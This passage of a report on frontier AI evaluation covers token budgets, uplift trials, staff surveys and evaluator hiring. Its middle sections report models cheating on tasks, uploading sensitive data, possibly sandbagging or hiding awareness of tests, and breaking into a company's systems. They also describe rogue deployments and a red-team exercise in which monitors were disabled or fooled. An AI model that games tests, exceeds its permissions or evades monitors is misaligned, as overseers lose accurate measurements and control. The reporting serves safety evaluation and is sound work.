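where r is the number of tokens the evaluator can use per minute, m is the number of minutes in the window and b is the number of tokens in each run. Suppose a developer allows 2 million tokens a minute and four evaluators share the connection equally, which gives each of them 500,000. Five days around the clock contain 7,200 minutes, so each evaluator can use 3.6 billion tokens.

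| Tokens per run | Runs in five days | Tasks covered, at six runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1,440 | 240 |
| 5 million | 720 | 120 |
| 10 million | 360 | 60 |
| 32 million | 112 | 18 |
| 50 million | 72 | 12 |
| 100 million | 36 | 6 |

METR's January suite has 228 tasks, so this evaluator could run all of them only at the smallest budget. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, and 1,000 runs of that length would take 44 days.

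These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because many runs finish well before they reach the budget, especially on short tasks. More runs would also be possible if the limit didn't count text the model re-reads from earlier steps. But the calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong. If the evaluator loses two of the five days to a faulty version of the model, every number of runs in the table falls by 40%. Hiring engineers or renting more computers would not add any runs, because the developer's token limit determines how many are possible.

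Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can estimate a model's performance from fewer samples if they can see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This should help most with questions that have short answers, because on a task that takes thousands of steps, the evaluator still has to let the model work through them.

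### How much computing to give each run

An evaluator with a fixed supply of tokens has to choose between testing a model briefly on many tasks and testing it thoroughly on a few. It also has to divide its engineers' time between improving the scaffold and running tests.

Putting too little work into the scaffold can make an evaluation understate a model's ability. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's usual scaffold. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks were not identical. Still, an evaluator in a hurry might reasonably have chosen the developer's scaffold, and would then have reported a time horizon well under half of the one METR found with its own.

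To find out how much the token budget matters, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI gave six models far more tokens than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on the same scaffold, using 398 tasks from five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made ten runs at each task, for a total of 23,880 runs. In five of the ten, the scaffold told the model whether its answers were correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and when the text of the run grew too long, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part.

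The researchers then compared the score at the budget evaluators typically use with the score at the larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
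| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages hide wide differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks. Typical budgets for software tasks were already large, so the small gains there do not show that tokens are unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from a smaller budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. Only HealthBench showed almost no benefit from a bigger budget.

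Extra tokens kept helping for longest on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data from 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI reports that about 8% of these tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model succeeded at it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

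Stopping runs early therefore greatly shortens the measured time horizon. For its hacking tasks, AISI uses the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per run and about 14 hours with 50 million. On the illustrative connection above, only the smaller budget allows METR's whole suite to be run in five days. An evaluator who used that budget for hacking tasks would measure a horizon about one-seventh as long as with the larger one.

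A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The longest tasks are also the ones that can set an upper bound, so if the evaluator counts unfinished runs as failures, the bound may reflect the budget rather than the model.

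A fixed token budget also distorts the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, AISI's hacking horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling every 4.7 months at the lower budget, so growth 60% faster would mean a doubling about every three months. Evaluators who fix the budget to keep models comparable will probably understate the newest models' abilities by a growing margin.

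The highest scores may overstate what a model can do in ordinary use. The experiment counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback from the scaffold on whether it was right, and 9.3 when it did not. Someone who asks a model a hard medical question has no such feedback, but an attacker does, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails. The generous conditions are therefore realistic for the hacking tasks, where understating a model's ability would matter most.

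Adding more tokens also stops helping at some point. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run but saw only modest improvement beyond 5 million. Finding that point can take up an entire research budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four AI agents five runs at each problem, with 100 million tokens per run, and had enough computing power for only fourteen problems. That comes to 28 billion tokens, which would take about 39 days on the shared connection in the example.

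A sensible compromise is to start every task with a modest budget, then continue only the unfinished runs, beginning with the longest tasks. This requires a platform that can save and resume runs. AISI is looking for the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks, and for ways to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs. Such predictions would save a lot of computing, but they are a weak basis for an upper bound on a model's abilities as long as some abilities appear only at high budgets.

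### Cheating and the work of checking

A generous budget also gives a model more time to find ways to cheat, which METR defines as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. When a run seems to have succeeded by cheating, reviewers normally re-score it as a failure.

The procedure worked well for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used GPT-5 to screen 385 runs for cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27, and reviewers decided that 14 of them were real cheating. Re-scoring those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, lowered the time horizon from roughly 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. METR would have reached the same conclusion about risk with either set of scores.

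Seven months later, counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as successes instead of failures raised METR's estimate about 24-fold, from 11.3 hours to more than 270. The same change had made a difference of about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR excluded Sol's cheating runs, the upper end of the confidence interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

None of these methods shows whether the model could have solved the task without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that it couldn't, but a model may well take a shortcut on a task it can do. Counting the run as a success gives full credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so almost nothing constrained the top of the curve. Excluding them probably also favours the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026),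 which covers March to June, found that AI agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks. If models cheat most where they would otherwise fail, excluding those runs removes mainly failures.

The direct solution would be to close the loopholes, make the rules clearer and run the tasks again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help even before engineers repair the software. But repairing and rerunning the tasks takes more engineering time and more access to the model. METR instead relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company whose model it was testing.

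OpenAI had also seen the behaviour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the company gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that its employees had previously given earlier models. In about one coding task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this kind of behaviour, because it suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour.

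In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The model may have been less aware of the tests or, as OpenAI acknowledged, it may have been aware without mentioning it. METR saw plenty of reasoning about the test environment in its runs, and it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying if training had taught it to avoid detection. Reviewers therefore can't treat a transcript with no visible problems as proof that the model behaved honestly.

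Reviewing flagged runs adds to the evaluators' workload. Suppose that software flags 7% of 1,000 runs, the same share as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that two people each spend an hour on every flagged run. The review would take 140 hours, or about six working days for a team of three. If the next model cheats more and the share rises to 30%, the team would need 600 hours, or 25 working days, which is longer than even the 20 days in the EU's code. The hour per run is an assumption, and the actual time would grow with the token budget because longer runs have more to read.

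Reviewers can save time by starting with the longest tasks, where a few disputed runs may decide the result. This order would not have fixed the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate, because reviewers could identify the cheating but could not tell from the runs what would have happened without it.

### Shared platforms, automatic review and earlier access

Evaluators used to write much of their own software for running tests. METR built its Vivaria platform in 2023, but in January 2026 it announced a move to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI that many other evaluators use. McFadyen and colleagues also ran their main experiment on Inspect. METR has since released Hawk, a system for running large evaluations in the cloud, and says at least one government unit uses it. When evaluators share software, one team's fix can help everyone, and a task written for one organisation is easier to run at another.

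Changing platforms takes work, though. When METR introduced its new suite and moved to Inspect, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed substantial scaffold changes. A common platform can also spread a mistake to every evaluator who uses it. It helps mainly by reducing broken runs and setup time, so a team short of engineers will benefit much more than one waiting for tokens or reviewers.

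Automatic review saves the most human time. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, it reduced the number of runs that people had to judge for cheating from 385 to 27. On a collection of known cheating by other models, METR's monitor caught 95% of cases at a similar rate of false alarms. That result is little evidence of how well the monitor catches new methods of cheating, which a new frontier model is the most likely to invent. Evaluators can check for missed cheating by having people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag.

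Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. In an earlier test, METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples in which the reasoning showed a model holding back. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the monitor flagged seven runs, and reviewers judged them all to be false alarms. METR could look for signs of holding back in only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, some of them from an early version. It found no evidence of underperformance but acknowledged that it might have missed it.

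Earlier access would reduce the time pressure before release. An evaluator who receives a version of the model during training can debug the connection, choose a scaffold and repair tasks before the final version arrives, as METR partly did in November 2025. The evaluator could then use the short window before release to confirm results. Some tests would still need repeating because the early findings might not hold for the final model, but a team that has already solved its technical problems can repeat them quickly.

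Another argument for starting sooner is safety. Apollo Research chief executive Marius Hobbhahn argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before any public release. Axios cites a case in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. METR has made a similar case since January 2025, when it published a post, listed in its *Updates*, on why testing before release does not adequately manage the risk.

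METR has begun to assess whole companies at intervals instead of waiting for each new model. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considers periodic assessment much more promising than testing each new model for risks from misalignment. It gives evaluators time to study how a company uses and monitors its AI. But a model that appears just after one assessment may be in use for months before the next, so companies would still need some tests of individual models.

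### Voluntary access and the developers' reply

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, blames most of these difficulties on developers not having to let outsiders in. He told Axios that an evaluator who depends on developers for voluntary access has "to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short windows and limited connections. A developer loses little by offering five days instead of twenty, and an evaluator who refuses the shorter period may get nothing.

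The history partly supports him. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from the following year, found no sign that METR had received special access since. Access has since improved a good deal without any general law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Developers can therefore give evaluators very deep access voluntarily, but they decide who gets it. Other evaluators who work with Anthropic have less access and weaker rights to publish.

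Developers reply that access has drawbacks. Some safety information could help people misuse the models, and details of computing and training are commercially sensitive, as Anthropic explained in an announcement covered by Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators can also be targets for theft. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Testing also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up safeguards and answer questions, and a long testing window can delay a release.

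Charnock and colleagues take these burdens seriously but think developers can probably reduce them with methods from other industries. For example, an evaluator can work through a connection that never exposes the model's parameters, using a temporary account that expires when the work is done. Standard terms would save both sides from negotiating each evaluation separately, and a single liaison at the developer could handle questions. These measures address concerns about security and staff time better than concerns about trade secrets, because the facts a company most wants to hide may be the ones that matter for judging risk.

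As a compromise, Anthropic shows METR a great deal but limits what METR can publish. Under the October agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions. The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Deeper access made METR better informed, but readers still had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

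A legal right of access would strengthen evaluators' position, but the rule would have to set a token allowance as well as a minimum number of days. Twenty business days span four weeks. At the 500,000 tokens a minute in the earlier example, an evaluator working around the clock for all 28 days could complete 630 runs of 32 million tokens, well short of the 1,000 that METR launches.

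## Trials, surveys and open-ended challenges when fixed tests run out

Once the best models solve most of a task suite, more testing time or a larger token budget helps little. Evaluators who still need an upper bound on a model's capabilities then have to rely more on people, by measuring how much the model helps them, asking daily users what it cannot do, or having experts judge its work on problems with no set answer.

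### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people who work with an AI model to people who work without it. The result is closer to the actual danger than a benchmark score, because a novice who wants to misuse a model must ask it the right questions, notice when it is wrong and carry out its instructions by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory, which tested whether AI models helped novices with the laboratory skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

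The team advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience who could attend for the whole trial. It paid the 153 participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people at random to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

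The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of significance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

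The interval is wide because so few people finished. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect is roughly

n = 8.57 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it. Before the trial, the team assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which gives about 72 people per group. At the 6.6% that the internet group actually achieved, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 350 per group, or 700 in all. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

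They also warn against treating the result as a worst case. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. More practised users might have got more from the same models. However, the team supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The trial was slow compared with the pace of releases. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, noted in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared during its eight weeks. The team gave participants GPT-5 when it came out, but only 15 days remained. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. If the time horizons of frontier models double every four months, they had doubled almost twice by then. Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

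Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. Several models can share one trial, since adding another is easy once the participants are there. He accepts that this works only where a developer can reverse its decision. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts after a worrying trial result, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

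Shorter trials can finish before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one in which 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a novel biological workflow. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without, but there was no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In another trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. This makes the newer model look less helpful, but its users had three days and the earlier group had four. Anthropic had set its danger level at 1.8 failures, far fewer than either group averaged.

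Trials on a computer are also easier to organise than trials in a laboratory, but they can produce different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices spent up to 13 hours on a problem, and access to AI models helped them substantially. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory, so physical skill may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who skipped laboratory trials to save time could end up much more worried than one who ran them.

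### METR's developer productivity trials

METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 to test whether AI speeds up software developers, which is part of the larger question of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Because each developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill largely cancelled out and a small group was enough. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

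That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. The finding about self-assessment is more lasting. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?").

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) announced in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

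Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures 10%. The error grows as AI improves, because the jobs people most dislike doing by hand are the ones where AI saves the most time.

Other faults were less serious. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

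METR is therefore changing the design, but each option has drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to give up AI for a while. If METR assigned each developer, rather than each job, to one condition, developers would have no reason to withhold particular jobs, but even fewer would agree to take part, and the trial would need more of them. METR could also set the jobs itself, but then it would have to write tasks again.

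### Anthropic's survey of its staff

A survey needs no control group and is quick enough for a developer to run before a release. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on a survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

Anthropic turned to its staff because its automated tests were no longer reassuring. In one test, the model had to make code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold one with an experimental scaffold. The model also scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold.

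Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two said the model could already do so. Several of the other five had given answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

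METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence inadequate. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. It also thought contacting only those who had given the worrying answers could push opinion in one direction, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Staff could read in the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide on the threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

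METR considered the answer options a more serious fault. The most sceptical option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage. It also recommended a larger sample. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said no from the start, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would narrow that margin, but it would not make respondents better judges of a model they had used only briefly.

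METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on its own test results and partly on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research. Anthropic did not have this second kind of evidence when it had to decide on the release. METR received the supporting documents on 6 March and finished its review on 27 April, well after the model came out.

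Later surveys have strengthened the case for caution about self-reported gains. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed their work, the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. METR's own employees reported the smallest change in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this before. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reported, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures measure different things, since speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence for that reason and because people had answered with little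 effort.

### Open-ended challenges and company-wide assessment

An open-ended challenge gives a model a broad problem, and experts in the field judge what it produces. METR used eight of them in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. They ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Eight problems are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but they can reveal weaknesses that a pass mark doesn't show. The models did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent than on work they could easily check.

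Besides the challenges, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI how they used AI agents internally. It wanted to find out whether agents inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. That depends on what the agents can do, whether they would try, and whether the company would notice and stop them.

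To judge whether agents would try, METR collected incidents in which they had deceived people or exceeded their instructions, including some that the companies had reported privately. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, to judge whether a company would notice. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR confirmed, partly from confidential information about the design of current models, that these models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Monitors can read that reasoning, which is the equivalent of the researcher's notes. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

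METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or sustain it against a determined effort to shut it down. A test of a single model could at most have supported the claim about ability. The conclusion about large deployments depends on the companies' defences, so METR could set a limit on the risk without showing that the models had no dangerous skills. However, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

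This kind of assessment takes many hours of skilled work. Suppose four companies each enter one model in eight challenges, and two experts each spend five hours judging each attempt. One attempt per model at each challenge would take 320 hours of judging, and the next round would take the same. A scoring program, by contrast, takes almost no work to reuse. METR's later study of Anthropic included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

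Deep access does not guarantee a precise answer either. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic's redactions prevented outsiders from settling the matter. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

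### Whether these methods relieve the shortage of tasks

| Method | Calendar time | People needed | What the evidence supports | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology trial (Hong and colleagues) | Eight weeks of sessions, nearly eight months from first session to publication | 153 novices, and four organisers for over a year | A rough limit on how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory | Low, apart from access without safety filters |
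| METR's second productivity trial | About six months from start to report | 57 experienced developers | Probably some speed-up, of unknown size | Low, because the tools were public |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Short enough to finish before release | 16 employees | Weak evidence about work at one company | Complete: Anthropic chose the respondents and wrote the questions |
| Frontier Risk Report | Two to three months | METR staff, and company staff to answer questions | A limit on the risk from agents inside four companies, for a few months | High, for both models and information |

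The two slowest methods in the table, the biology trial and the productivity trial, needed little help from developers, while the fastest, the staff survey, depended entirely on one developer. Giving up fixed tests is therefore not enough to give an evaluator both speed and independence.

None of these methods removes the need to write good tasks. Hong and colleagues designed five laboratory tasks and misjudged how hard they were. On the second day they relaxed the rule for moving on from the opening exercise because so few people had passed it. After the sessions ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they also lowered the standard for producing a virus. The Frontier Risk Report drew on six benchmarks, and METR's agreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 rested partly on METR's own fixed suite. The productivity trials came closest to avoiding the work of writing tasks because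 the developers brought their own jobs, but METR then ran short of people willing to do those jobs without AI.

Trials can also take more of people's time than the fixed tests they replace. Participants in the biology trial attended 37 sessions on average and spent about 22,600 hours in total, seven times the 3,200 hours Chan estimates for timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks. The trial used novices, who are far easier to find than the specialists needed for those timings, but testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons requires experts. Righetti expects such trials to be substantially harder because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

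One advantage of laboratory trials over a task suite is that researchers could use the same tasks for years. Only about 6% of the participants completed the core tasks, so the tasks could still show a large improvement with much stronger models. But participants learn from taking part, so each new trial needs another group of novices, half of whom must agree to spend eight weeks without AI.

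## Finding and keeping skilled evaluators

Hong and colleagues recruited novices for their laboratory trial by advertising around Boston. People who can design such a trial, or judge whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, are much harder to find. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in the summer of 2026 that a shortage of talent was limiting METR more than a shortage of money. The shortage is worse for some jobs than others, because "evaluator" covers several kinds of work.

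### The jobs an evaluator does

A task designer invents problems and writes the programs that score them. A domain expert, such as a virologist or a professional hacker, supplies knowledge about a danger and attempts tasks to show how hard they are. An elicitation engineer builds the scaffold and keeps large batches of runs going. A transcript reviewer reads what the model did and decides whether it succeeded without cheating. A risk analyst combines the results and judges whether they justify a decision, such as releasing the model.

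Domain experts are the easiest to hire by the hour. METR pays outside professionals to attempt its tasks, and Anthropic needed its 20 biologists for only three days. Short contracts suit this work because the evaluator can describe it in advance and the expert doesn't need to know about scaffolds or statistics. But risk modelling can require sensitive information that few biologists have clearance to see, which limits who can be hired.

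Many software engineers have the basic skills for elicitation, so evaluation organizations mainly have to compete with the rest of the technology industry to hire them. Contract work can serve as a long trial. In spring 2026, for example, METR moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time posts. Some transcript review is routine, such as seeing that a model copied the expected answer from a hidden file, and a competent programmer can do it. Deciding whether an odd but successful method broke the rules requires knowing what the task's author wanted to measure. This work often falls to the author, who then has less time to write new tasks.

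Risk analysis is probably the hardest job to give to a contractor. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the staff survey and objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could automate the work fully. A contractor with a checklist could have confirmed every figure in the section without noticing this omission.

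Some posts combine several of these jobs. In 2024 METR advertised for someone to lead the building of evaluations and asked for leadership, engineering talent and good research direction. The person had to write clear code quickly, estimate how long work would take, and weigh how informative an evaluation would be against the effort of building and running it. If one applicant in ten were good enough at each of leadership, engineering and research direction, and the three abilities were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would qualify. The real proportion is probably higher, since good engineers often have good research judgment too. METR could divide the post among three people, each from a far larger pool, but they would spend part of their time explaining their work to one another, and a designer who can't program may propose tasks that take months to build.

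### METR's hiring in 2026

Barnes was speaking to Business Insider, which visited METR's office in July. Business Standard reported that METR had about 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes would ideally make METR many times larger and could raise the money to do it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) ("Unable to hire even at $500,000 a year, the AI safety industry faces a talent shortage"). Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that the shortage already limited how many questions METR could study, particularly about how models reason internally.

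METR had sounded much more positive in its report covering March to June 2026. It said that strong interest from candidates and generous donations had helped it hire excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes, as well as an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit.

METR can hire well and still hire far fewer people than it wants. Some of its hiring successes also added little to the supply of evaluators, because the contractors who became employees were already working for METR, and operations staff save researchers time but can't do their research. METR also wrote its report for its funders, while Barnes, its chief executive, was partly advertising jobs when she told a business publication that she had money but couldn't find staff.

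Headcounts give a rough idea of the pace of growth. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person organisation in April. Three and a half months later it had 35 people, an increase of 17%. At that rate, METR would take about 16 months to double. Both headcounts are round numbers, so the true rate could be quite different. Even at twice the rate, METR would have fewer than 100 people a year later.

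METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, but its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that it gives no equity, 金融界 reports. When a developer's value is rising fast, its shares can be worth more to an employee than the salary, so $503,000 may still be the lower offer. To protect its independence, METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, but recruits from a developer may still own shares in a company they will have to evaluate. METR tries to reduce such conflicts and discloses those that remain, though disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to favor the company.

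Recruitment also takes time from existing evaluators, who are already scarce. METR's candidates may face a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and a work trial in the office. If each serious candidate takes 20 hours of staff time and METR hires one in ten, each hire would require 200 hours. Doubling a staff of 35 would take 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work, not including training.

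### Does higher pay prove that experts are scarce?

Esposito and Zhang present pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training or evaluation work through the hiring platform micro1. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while those on routine tasks earned almost nothing extra.

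To isolate the effect of difficulty, Esposito and Zhang sorted the tasks into four groups by a combined score of rated difficulty, completion time and variation in quality. After they adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher in the hardest group than in the easiest. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour in her main job might therefore get $105 an hour for an easy task and $133 for a hard one. The gap remained large when they also adjusted for completion time, so they concluded that clients are paying for scarce good judgment and not just for extra effort.

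Esposito has an interest in this conclusion. *No Last Mile*, a companion paper on micro1's website (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), lists him as the company's chief economist and Ansari as its chief executive. Zhang is affiliated with Harvard University. micro1 recruits and supplies these experts, so it gains if clients think they are scarce. The figures may well be right, but they are hard for outsiders to check because the full wage study was still an unpublished manuscript in May 2026.

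High pay can also have other causes, as the companion paper helps to explain. In Ansari and colleagues' model, a worker's hourly wage is

w = p × a

where p is the price of a unit of effective work on a given type of task, and a is how many units that worker produces in an hour. Each worker chooses the type of task that pays them most. Suppose every type of task pays $50 a unit. Someone who produces 2 units an hour on routine tasks and 2.6 on hard ones will choose the hard ones and earn $130 instead of $100. This is a 30% premium even though hard work costs the client no more per unit than easy work. A shortage would raise p, but Esposito and Zhang observe only w. Allowing for credentials and experience removes some of the difference in productivity, but two doctors with the same degree and the same years of practice can still differ a good deal.

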